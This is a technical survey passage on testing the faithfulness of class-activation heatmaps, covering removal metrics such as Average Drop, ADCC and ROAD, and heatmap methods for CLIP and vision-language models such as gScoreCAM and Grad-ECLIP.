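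Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from trained and untrained networks to the choice of task. When a picture contains only one digit, an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, so both maps could be correct. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both objects for an untrained one.

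Yona and Greenfeld's results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But their evidence is mostly example images, and they did not test Guided Grad-CAM. The finding also doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one centred object, because the map would look much the same whether or not it reflected what the network had learned.

A heatmap fails most clearly when it stays exactly the same while the logits change a lot. Eigen-CAM would fail this way if only the head were randomized, because it doesn't use the head.

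### What the removal scores reward

The other type of test changes the image and keeps the model fixed. Several of the scores from these tests have appeared in earlier comparisons, and a heatmap can do well on each for different reasons.

| Score | Calculation | Better | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove pixels from hottest to coldest and take the area under the curve of the target's probability | Lower | Ranking first the pixels that the score can't do without |
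| Insertion | Add pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order and take the area under the curve | Higher | Ranking first the pixels that are enough for a high score |
| Average Drop | Multiply the image by the heatmap and measure the share of confidence lost | Lower | Keeping the evidence visible, which large maps do easily |
| Coherency | Make a new heatmap from that masked image and correlate it with the original | Higher | Maps that barely change when their own cold areas go dark |
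| Complexity | Average the values of the normalised heatmap | Lower | Small or faint maps |
| ADCC | Combine Average Drop, coherency and complexity | Higher | Doing reasonably well on all three |
| ROAD | Compare the confidence left after removing cold pixels with that left after removing hot ones | Higher | Putting the pixels in the right order |

Average Drop comes from the Grad-CAM++ paper. If $Y_i$ is the model's confidence in the class for the full image $i$ and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked image, then over $N$ images

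$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

The drop in confidence should be divided by the confidence for the full image, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. If masking raises the confidence, the drop counts as zero, and a companion score reports how often this happens. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with the masked image's confidence as the denominator, which would turn the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 into 100% and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 into 700%. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula will get numbers that can't be compared with results based on the full image's confidence.

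The Grad-CAM++ paper reports an Average Drop of 36.84% for its own method on ImageNet, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and interprets this as greater faithfulness. A simpler explanation is that Grad-CAM++ maps cover more of the image and so hide less of it. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, measured both the drop and the size of the maps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They also included Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left pixel. These are their results for VGG-16, in per cent:

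| Method | Average Drop | Deletion | Insertion | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM has almost no drop because it leaves the photograph almost untouched. Among the real methods, though, map size doesn't fully explain the drop, since Score-CAM's maps were smaller than Grad-CAM++'s and still had a lower drop.

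Fake-CAM also beat Grad-CAM at insertion, by 35.70 to 19.56. Nearly all its pixels have the same value, so the order in which they are inserted depends only on how the program breaks ties. Comparison with this useless map shows that an insertion score in the thirties is unremarkable on this network.

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM reproduces the exact CAM if the target layer feeds directly into the pooling, and Grad-CAM++ does not. Yet Grad-CAM++ did better on Average Drop (12.82 against 32.99), deletion (14.10 against 17.49) and insertion (53.51 against 48.48). CAM divides the logit among 49 cells, whereas a removal test measures how the probability changes when pixels are taken out, so a map can break down the logit exactly and still predict those changes badly.

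### How a useless map gets a good ADCC

Poppi and colleagues designed ADCC to expose maps like Fake-CAM. It is the harmonic mean of three values, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{AD}} \right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is close to zero. One of those parts is 1 minus the heatmap's complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is almost zero.

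Domeniconi and colleagues get around this with a map they call HalfCAM. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. These two pixels fix the ends of the scale, so normalisation leaves the rest at 0.5. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. Multiplying a photograph by it only dims the picture, which a classifier may well tolerate. If we assume an Average Drop of 0.1, then

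$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.9}} = \frac{3}{4.11} \approx 0.73$$

In the tests by Poppi and colleagues, Grad-CAM had an ADCC of 0.54 on VGG-16 and 0.70 on ResNet-18, so a map that contains no information about the image or the model would score higher than Grad-CAM on both. If the drop were 0.2, a dimmer map with a value of 0.3 everywhere would score about 0.82, level with the highest score of any real method in their comparison.

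The assumed drops are only illustrations, but the problem also occurs in practice. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks and found that its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

ADCC is still in use. *JAFAR* (2025) includes it in an evaluation of Grad-CAM maps from a vision transformer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* mentions the problem with Fake-CAM but still uses ADCC as one of its three main scores. Another of the three, Average Drop in Deletion, would give HalfCAM a poor score. It multiplies the image by the inverted heatmap, which darkens the hot region, so a good map should cause a large drop in the model's confidence. HalfCAM's values of 0.5 stay at 0.5 when inverted, so it produces the same dim photograph and the same small drop as the uninverted map.

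### Masked images are unlike the training images

In removal tests, as with Score-CAM's masks, the model's confidence may fall only because the picture looks strange. A hole can even suggest another class, for example if its edge looks like part of an object.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with this by removing, for example, the hottest 30% of pixels from every training and test image, then training a new network from scratch and measuring its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with such holes, they aren't new to it at test time. If accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are removed instead, the heatmaps must have marked useful information.

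But ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its head, and the heatmap correctly shows this. A network retrained without the heads can learn to use the tails, and its accuracy may hardly change, so ROAR would give a correct map a poor score. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a long winding gap suggests a snake. ROAR also needs a separate training run for each combination of heatmap method and share of removed pixels. Its result describes a method on a whole dataset, so it can't check a single heatmap.

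ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original network and makes the damage less obvious. It fills each removed area by blending it with its surroundings and adds a little noise. In the version that Domeniconi and colleagues use, it removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once from the coldest up and once from the hottest down. The score is the average difference in confidence:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left( f(X_{\mathrm{cold},k}) - f(X_{\mathrm{hot},k}) \right)$$

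where $K$ is the set of shares and $f$ is the model's probability for the class. Suppose the confidence is 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.65 after removing cold pixels, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing hot ones. The differences are 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.55, so the ROAD score is 0.55.

The subtraction gives ROAD a natural zero point, which deletion and insertion lack. If the order of the pixels is random, removing them from either end does the same damage on average, so the expected score is zero. The filled image is still artificial, however. If the removed area is large, blending produces a smooth smear that real photographs seldom contain.

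### Shapes on Where's Waldo backgrounds

To find out which of these scores to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues made images for which they knew the correct heatmap. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and randomised each shape's colour, size, rotation and position. All six classes shared the same set of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help identify the class, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes. The researchers therefore used the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap.

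The team ran five CAM methods and five other attribution methods on ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They compared each map with the correct one by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern of values. They then checked how closely each faithfulness score followed this similarity.

They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, so a program can remove a beak or a wing and measure the true effect on the model. The FunnyBirds score averages three properties: whether the map captures the parts the model needs, whether the importance it gives each part matches the effect of removing that part, and whether it highlights the right parts when the target class changes.

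Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the ground truth on both datasets, even though it is one of the most widely used scores. The strongest on the Waldo images was ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose. It is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}} \right)^{-1}$$

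On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. The paper charts the correlations without printing the values, and calls them Pearson in the text but Spearman in part of the caption, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

Both ROAD and ARCC gave low scores to HalfCAM, to an almost uniform map like Fake-CAM and to a map of random values. For example, if a map has HalfCAM's coherency and complexity and a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06.

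There are several reasons for caution about ARCC:

- A network can recognise a triangle from a single corner. High accuracy proves that it ignored the background, but not that it used the whole shape. A map that correctly highlighted the corner would get a low similarity.
- Cosine similarity favours tight maps. A uniform patch of heat twice the size of the shape scores only 0.71, even if it covers the shape completely. ARCC also rewards tight maps, through its complexity term, which may explain why it beat ROAD on the Waldo images but not on FunnyBirds.
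- The CAM methods used the end of the first stage of each network. The ranking of the scores may be different for maps from the last layer, which most people use.
- ARCC changes with the contrast of a map. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised the values of one Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which spreads the heat without changing the order of the pixels, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They count this sensitivity as an advantage. But it also means that someone could probably raise ARCC by squaring a map's values, which concentrates the heat without adding any information.
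- ROAD can be zero or negative, and the harmonic mean doesn't work for such values. A program needs a rule for these cases, and the choice affects the averages.

Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. They also use ARCC to evaluate their own method, RefineCAM, which makes maps more concentrated. Their study is good evidence against relying on Average Drop or ADCC, but much weaker evidence for choosing ARCC over plain ROAD, which is easier to interpret.

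### What a random control adds

Many applied papers show heatmaps without testing them. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) notes that earlier studies of crop disease present selected heatmaps without measuring how well they agree with expert annotations. Measuring this would be an improvement, but it would test localisation rather than faithfulness.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) tested their heatmaps in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*. Their small network recognises 38 hand signs from photographs, and they wanted to know whether its predictions depended on the hand or on the classroom behind it. They ran deletion and insertion on 200 test images, with a blurred copy of each image as the baseline and a random ranking of the pixels as a control.

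| Order of pixels | Deletion | Insertion | Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not measured |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

Random pixels get an insertion score of 0.605, so Grad-CAM++'s 0.774 is less impressive than it looks. It is about 43% of the way from the random score to the maximum of 1, while Grad-CAM's score is about 72% of the way. A deletion score of 0.081 is low compared with the random score for this network and this baseline.

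The Grad-CAM++ maps clearly beat the random order on the other two tests, but their Average Drop was 97.40%, much worse than Grad-CAM's. Here they were more compact than the Grad-CAM maps, so multiplying the image by them hid nearly everything. In the ImageNet tests, they were larger than the Grad-CAM maps and had a better (lower) Average Drop.

Ahmed and Syfullah's results support the claim that the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highly affect the prediction more than randomly chosen pixels do. This is weaker than their conclusion that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. Random pixels are also a weak control because they are scattered, whereas the highlighted pixels form one solid patch, and removing a solid patch might affect the prediction more wherever it is. A round blob in the middle of every image would be a stricter control, as would a heatmap from another photograph,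 which has a realistic size and smoothness.

They also randomised the weights of the classifier head and the last stage, and the maps became nearly uniform. This shows that the maps depend on learned weights. But the last stage contains the target layer, so the feature maps changed too. Randomising only the head would have tested whether the maps depend on how the network uses its features. They judged the change by looking at example images instead of measuring how similar the maps were, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned that visual inspection can mislead.

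### A minimal test

The following procedure needs no retraining and works for any CAM method.

1. Choose the target score, the layer and a random sample of a few hundred images before looking at any heatmaps. Include images that the model got wrong.
2. Randomise the head, with several different random draws. Compare the maps before ReLU with a correlation that keeps the signs, and record how much the logits changed.
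3. Run ROAD, or both deletion and insertion, with at least two ways of filling the removed pixels, such as a blurred copy and a blend with the surroundings.
4. Run the same test on a random order, a centred blob and heatmaps borrowed from other images.
5. Report how often the real map beat each control, as well as the averages.
6. Before making a claim about one image, cover the hot region and run the model again. Then cover other regions of the same size for comparison.

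| Outcome | What one can say |
|---|---|
| The logits change a lot but the map doesn't | The map does not explain how this head reaches its score |
| The logits and the map both change | The map depends on the head, though it may still be wrong |
| Neither changes much | The test was too weak, so randomise more layers |
| The map beats the random order but not the blob or the borrowed maps | It may only show where objects usually are |
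| The map beats all the controls with both kinds of filling | Its ranking says something about which pixels affect the score in these images |
| The result depends on the filling | The test doesn't settle whether the map is faithful |
| Covering the hot region lowers the score more than covering other regions | In this image, the score depends more on that region than on the others tested |
| Covering the hot region changes little | Either the map is wrong or the model has enough evidence elsewhere; covering several regions together can help to tell which |

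## Heatmaps for CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It compares an image with whatever prompt the user types, so the target score for a CLIP heatmap is normally the similarity between the two. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $F_I$, a text encoder turns the prompt into a vector $F_T$ of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

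$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{|F_I|\,|F_T|}$$

To classify a photograph, a program scores it against one prompt per class, such as "goldfish" and "tench", and picks the highest.

### Replacing the class logit

CLIP's image encoder can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, and the original CAM fits neither. As *gScoreCAM* points out, CLIP's ResNets lack the final global average pooling and classification layer that CAM uses. They end in attention pooling, which averages the cells of the last grid with weights that the network computes for each image. If CLIP used plain averaging and a linear projection, the prompt's vector could replace the classifier's weights, and each cell's contribution to $F_I \cdot F_T$ could be calculated exactly. With attention pooling, no channel has a fixed weight. Grad-CAM needs only a differentiable score, so it can use $S$ directly.

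Dividing by $|F_I|$ changes what the gradient means, though. Suppose the image vector is (3, 4) and the prompt vector is (1, 0). The plain product $F_I \cdot F_T$ is 3 and its gradient with respect to the image vector is (1, 0), so only the first component matters. The cosine is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The second component now has a negative gradient because increasing it turns the image vector away from the prompt. Multiplying each component by its gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is always zero because making $F_I$ longer doesn't change the cosine. On a linear head without a bias, the positive and negative cells of a HiResCAM map for the cosine would therefore cancel exactly, however good the match. Such a map shows which regions turn the image vector towards the prompt, but it doesn't divide the score among them.

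Some programs also convert the similarities for several prompts into probabilities. A heatmap of one prompt's probability then depends on all the prompts. With only one prompt, the probability is always 1, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank.

### gScoreCAM

Score-CAM works on CLIP without gradients, but it is slow. RN50x16, a large CLIP ResNet, has 3,072 channels of 12 × 12 cells in its target layer, and each needs its own forward pass. gScoreCAM (2022) uses gradients to decide which channels are worth testing:

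1. Run the image and the prompt through CLIP once, then run one backward pass from their similarity.
2. Average each channel's gradient over all positions and keep the 300 channels with the highest averages.
3. Mask the image with each of these channels, as Score-CAM does, and compute the similarity between each masked copy and the prompt.
4. Turn the 300 similarities into weights with a softmax and add up the weighted channels.

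The scale of the similarities matters in step 4. CLIP multiplies its cosines by a learned factor of about 100 before it compares prompts. Cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 would give weights in a ratio of only 1.1 without this factor, and about 22,000 with it. The published weights were evidently far from equal. *gScoreCAM* measured how well each channel overlaps the object, then averaged these scores using each method's weights. The average was 0.038 with equal weights, 0.088 with Score-CAM's and 0.094 with gScoreCAM's. It was only 0.039 with Grad-CAM's weights, even after the team discarded the negative ones, which favoured Grad-CAM.

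The main test measured how well the heatmaps located objects named in the prompt. Each prompt was just a class name, except on PartImageNet, where it named a class and a part, because that dataset has boxes for parts such as a bird's wing. The scores are MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet-v2 and BoxAcc with Otsu's threshold for the other two datasets.

| Method | Image encoder | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet | Seconds per map |
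|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 | 0.21 |
| Group-CAM | RN50x16 | 50.85 | 13.06 | 6.16 | 1.99 |
| RISE | RN50x16 | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 | 166.57 |
| Score-CAM | RN50x16 | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 | 7.40 |
| HilaCAM | ViT-B/32 | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 | 0.26 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 | 0.84 |

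gScoreCAM is about as accurate as Score-CAM and more than seven times as fast. Its maps did better than Score-CAM's on small objects and in scenes with four or more kinds of object, while Score-CAM did better on large objects. Grad-CAM did remarkably badly. Its 38.90 on ImageNet-v2 is well below the 52.5 that *gScoreCAM* cites for a centred blob, though that figure is for ordinary ImageNet photographs and the older MaxBoxAcc. In a sample of 4,000 cases, the team found that the average Grad-CAM map was negative everywhere, which leaves little after ReLU. The cosine may contribute to this, because its gradient treats anything unrelated to the prompt as evidence against it.

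The gradients may contribute little to gScoreCAM's accuracy. A control with 300 randomly chosen channels scored 18.55 on COCO and 55.12 on ImageNet-v2. On COCO, about three quarters of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore comes from weighting channels by masked-image scores, even when the channels are random. Choosing them by gradient adds 2.3 points. The 20 channels with the highest gradients scored 15.72, worse than the 300 random ones. The team also chose 300 based on results on these two datasets, although anything from 300 to 600 scored nearly the same on COCO. I would treat gScoreCAM mainly as a faster Score-CAM.

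On ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP, gScoreCAM scored almost the same as HilaCAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass. The gap between gScoreCAM's 20.83 and HilaCAM's 12.82 therefore partly reflects their different image encoders.

### Patch tokens and the last block

ViT-B/32 cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and represents each square by a patch token of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image and collects information from the patch tokens. Each transformer block therefore outputs 50 vectors. To apply a CAM method, a program drops the class token's vector and arranges the other 49 row by row into a 7 × 7 × 768 array, which it can treat as 768 channels.

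CLIP computes $F_I$ from the class token alone. In the last block, the class token attends to the patch tokens entering the block, but the patch tokens leaving it can't affect the score, so the score's gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. *gScoreCAM* therefore uses the output of the second-to-last block.

A coding mistake can hide this problem. If a program averages the last block's gradients over all 50 tokens, including the class token, the average isn't zero. Multiplying it by the patch tokens then produces a plausible map from vectors that had no effect on the score.

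gScoreCAM's result on ViT-B/32 may be partly due to the coarse grid. Another possible reason is that patch tokens contain negative numbers. The channels of RN50x16 come after a ReLU, so zero means that the filter found nothing, and rescaling makes those places dark in the mask. In a transformer channel the most negative place becomes dark instead, although it may hold just as much information as the most positive one.

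### Why attention weights are not an explanation

Each attention layer already computes weights that look like a heatmap when laid over the photograph. The layer gives every token a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector. It compares the class token's query with the key of each patch token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.

The attention weights are the same whether the prompt is "dog" or "frisbee", because CLIP's image encoder never receives the text. They also show how much of a patch's value the class token takes in, but not how that value affects the similarity score. A patch with a weight of 0.9 contributes 0 if its value has no effect on the score, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.5 if its full value would raise the score by 5. An attention map would still show the first patch as nine times hotter. By the last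 layers, a patch token also no longer describes only its own square of the image, because earlier attention layers have mixed in information from elsewhere.

### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine attention weights with gradients. Later papers variously call this method HilaCAM, GAME or GAE. An earlier method, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), passed relevance back through the layers while keeping its total constant. The newer method also covers models in which image and text tokens attend to each other.

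For CLIP's image encoder, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the image and the prompt through the model and keep the attention weights $A^h_l$ of every layer $l$ and head $h$. Heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, each working on its own share of the channels.
2. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply weights and gradients, remove negative results and average over the $H$ heads:

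$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^h_l} \odot A^h_l \right)$$

4. Start with a table $R$ in which every token is relevant only to itself, with a value of 1. Update it from the first layer to the last by $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$.
5. Take the class token's row, drop its own entry and reshape the rest into the grid.

Suppose the first layer passes information from patch 2 to patch 1 with a value of 0.5, and the second passes information from patch 1 to the class token with a value of 0.4. After the first layer, patch 1's row contains 1 for itself and 0.5 for patch 2. The second layer adds 0.4 times that row to the class token's row, giving 0.4 for patch 1 and 0.2 for patch 2. Patch 2 therefore gets some heat, although it passed no information directly to the class token.

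In the last layer, the class token receives $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight of patch $i$ and $v_i$ its value. The gradient with respect to $a_i$ is $w \cdot v_i$, with $w = \partial S / \partial o$. The product in step 3 multiplies this gradient by $a_i$, which gives what the patch added to the class token, measured in the direction that raises the score. The result no longer has this meaning once the method removes negatives in each head and multiplies through several layers. The formula also skips the small networks between the attention layers, except for their effect on the gradients.

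Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, apply the method to the text encoder without the ReLU in step 3, so that a word can have a negative value if it lowers the similarity. They average the last three layers instead of multiplying values through several layers, because two negatives would make a positive and the result would be hard to interpret. They tested this on captions from FOIL, in which one noun has been replaced by a similar but wrong one. The wrong noun had the lowest value in 73.2% of cases with ViT-B/32 and in 83.6% with the much larger ViT-H/14. This is stronger evidence than overlap with a box, since the ReLU version can't give any word a negative value. The method was less accurate on less artificial text. In prompts for computer-generated images, only 36.5% of the words that the larger model flagged matched people's annotations.

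### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP starts from the same sum over patches in the last attention layer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, approximate the similarity by a weighted sum of the channels of $o$, using the gradients as weights. They then exchange the order of the sums, which gives each patch its own value:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic} \right), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

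Here $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of the value of patch $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for its position. If $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight, this is the last-layer term of relevance propagation with a single head. But CLIP's attention weights are so concentrated on a few patches that the result looked like a raw attention map. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced them with "loosened" weights, which are the products of the class token's query with the patches' keys, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without a softmax.

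Suppose these products, after the usual scaling, are 6, 4 and 0 for three patches. A softmax gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, but the loosened weights are 1, 0.67 and 0. The second patch had about a seventh of the first patch's influence but now gets two thirds of the first patch's weight. The map is easier to read but no longer shows what the class token received. It can also highlight patches that had almost no influence in the last layer.

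The table gives pointing-game results as well as deletion and insertion scores. The deletion and insertion scores come from a ViT-B/16 tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the true class as the prompt. They measure classification accuracy instead of the probability of one class.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
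| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 12.19% | 0.012 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 18.45% | 0.011 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 47.06% | 0.023 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 57.59% | 2.942 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 88.99% | 0.017 |

Grad-ECLIP has by far the best deletion score and ties with CLIP Surgery on insertion. Removing $\lambda_i$ lowered the combined score only to 0.118, so most of the improvement comes from the values and gradients.

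A random pixel order would get a combined score below zero, because the test stopped after half the pixels. The deletion images kept at least half of the photograph, and the insertion images showed at most half. Without a random-order control, we can't tell whether raw attention, at −0.134, is better or worse than chance. The reported p-values are weak evidence too, because they treat neighbouring steps of one curve as separate observations.

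A more serious concern is that Zhao and colleagues make the maps with a single attention head, whereas CLIP has twelve in this layer. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted the object's surroundings. Zhao and colleagues think the single-head map shows the target better. But CLIP may use the surroundings, in which case removing them by changing the attention mechanism would make the map tidier but less faithful. I would make both versions and run the removal test on each.

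Using more layers of the image encoder didn't improve Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps. On COCO captions, the combined score for image retrieval fell from 0.033 with the last layer alone to −0.044 with the last four and −0.183 with the last eight. For the text encoder, where Grad-ECLIP gives each word a value, using the last eight layers worked best.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. Everyone guessed without heatmaps first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

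### CLIP Surgery and the background problem

A simpler method compares the prompt's vector with each of the image encoder's final patch tokens. In an unmodified CLIP, this often gives a reversed map, in which the background matches the text better than the object does. CLIP Surgery tries to correct this by changing the encoder's structure when computing the patch features and by removing the part of those features that is common to many texts.

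A simplified example shows why the second step helps. Suppose a background patch has a similarity of 0.30 to each of "cat", "dog" and "lake", while a patch on the cat has similarities of 0.28, 0.18 and 0.17. The map for "cat" is then hotter on the background than on the cat. Subtracting each patch's average over the three texts leaves 0 for the background and 0.07 for the cat. Because the resulting map depends on which other texts are in the list, a caption should name them, just as it should name the reference class in Finer-CAM.

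The method outlines objects well. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, its overlap with object masks was 0.347, compared with 0.287 for Grad-ECLIP, but Grad-ECLIP did much better at deletion. They attribute the method's poor deletion score to nearly uniform heat across the object, which makes it hard to remove the most important pixels first. A more basic reason to doubt such maps as explanations is that the patch tokens at the end of the encoder don't affect CLIP's score. A high similarity there shows what a patch resembles, but CLIP may not have relied on it.

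### How the wording of the prompt changes the map

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, made Grad-CAM maps for different descriptions of the same picture. For an image with a green circle and a red square, the map for "a green circle" highlighted the circle, while the map for "a green square", which wasn't in the picture, highlighted both shapes. For a photograph of a dog behind a flower pot, the map for "a dog" highlighted the snout and paws, but the heat for "a dog behind a pot" spread over the dog, the pot and the background.

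They conclude that CLIP fails to tie a colour to the right shape. That fits other research, but these maps are weak evidence for it. There are only a few examples, and the method description places the target layer at the end of the encoder, where patch tokens should have no gradient. Even a model that bound colours to shapes perfectly might score "a green square" slightly higher for each object that matched only the colour or only the shape, and normalisation would make that small effect look strong. Comparing the similarity scores for "a green square" and "a red square" would test the claim more directly.

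Zhao and colleagues studied phrases more systematically, on 60 COCO photographs. They compared the Grad-ECLIP map for a phrase such as "young horse" with the sum of the maps for "young" and "horse". The average cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjective-noun phrases and 0.981 for verb-noun phrases. It fell to 0.787 and 0.723 when they multiplied the two maps instead, which would keep only the places that both words highlight. So a CLIP map for "young horse" is closer to a map of young things plus horses than to a map of the horse that is young, and it also highlights the other horses in the field.

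The similarities are high partly because Grad-ECLIP computes the position weights $\lambda_i$ from the image alone, so all its maps of one photograph share them, whatever the prompts are. But a heatmap on the right object doesn't confirm the whole phrase. When the adjective was wrong, as in "white horse" for a horse of another color, the map still covered the horse.

Some kinds of word, such as those for position, hardly affect the map. On 50 computer-drawn scenes of coloured solids, Zhao and colleagues compared the heat for a prompt with the objects it described. The cosine similarity was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the correct object. In a radiologist's prompt such as "opacity in the left lung", the word "left" may therefore have no influence on the map.

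### One map for each word

A heatmap for a whole prompt doesn't show which word produced the highlighted areas. Running CLIP again on single words gives a map for each, but a word may mean something different on its own. *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) keeps the whole prompt and compares each word's vector with every patch token at the end of the image encoder. Its method, TCLIP, repeats this for 25 slightly shifted copies of the image, moves the maps back into place, removes extreme values and averages the rest. Shifting the image moves the borders of the 32-pixel patches, so the average can show more detail than a 7 × 7 grid.

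TCLIP had a BoxAcc of 19.07 on COCO with ViT-B/32, well above relevance propagation's 12.82 and close to Score-CAM's result on the larger ResNet. ViT-B/32's coarse patch grid evidently doesn't prevent good boxes. TCLIP needs 25 forward passes and no gradients.

The test does little to show whether the method separates words, though, because most COCO class names are a single word, which leaves nothing to separate. The evidence for longer prompts is limited to example pictures, such as different maps for the woman, the dog and the cat in one sentence. Khan and Lee also claim the best pointing-game result, at 0.775, but they leave out Grad-ECLIP, for which Zhao and colleagues report 0.890. The figures for the other methods match those that Zhao and colleagues measured on ViT-B/16, so the comparison mixes two encoders.

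TCLIP's word-patch similarities don't add up to CLIP's score, although Khan and Lee describe them as a decomposition of it. CLIP computes the score from only the image's class token and the text's final token, and TCLIP discards both. The text encoder also processes text from left to right, so the vector for "dog" in "dog and cat" contains nothing about the cat. These maps can show which regions resemble a word in CLIP's vector space. One can test whether the word affected the score by deleting it from the prompt and measuring how the score changes.

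### Models that write text

A model that answers in sentences makes a new prediction for each token, a word or piece of a word. It computes

$$p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the user's question and $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far. Each token therefore has its own target score, and part of the evidence for it is text. After "a knife and", the word "fork" is likely even without a picture.

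The most direct adaptation of CAM uses the layer that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It applies that layer's weights for a word such as "fork" to the vector at each image position and arranges the results as a grid. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) uses the same calculation at a chosen layer, a method called a logit lens, and keeps it separate from the score of the word that the model writes. The cells of a CAM map average to the logit, but the model's score for "fork" comes from the vector at the end of the text so far, so this map shows which image positions resemble "fork" without dividing up its score.

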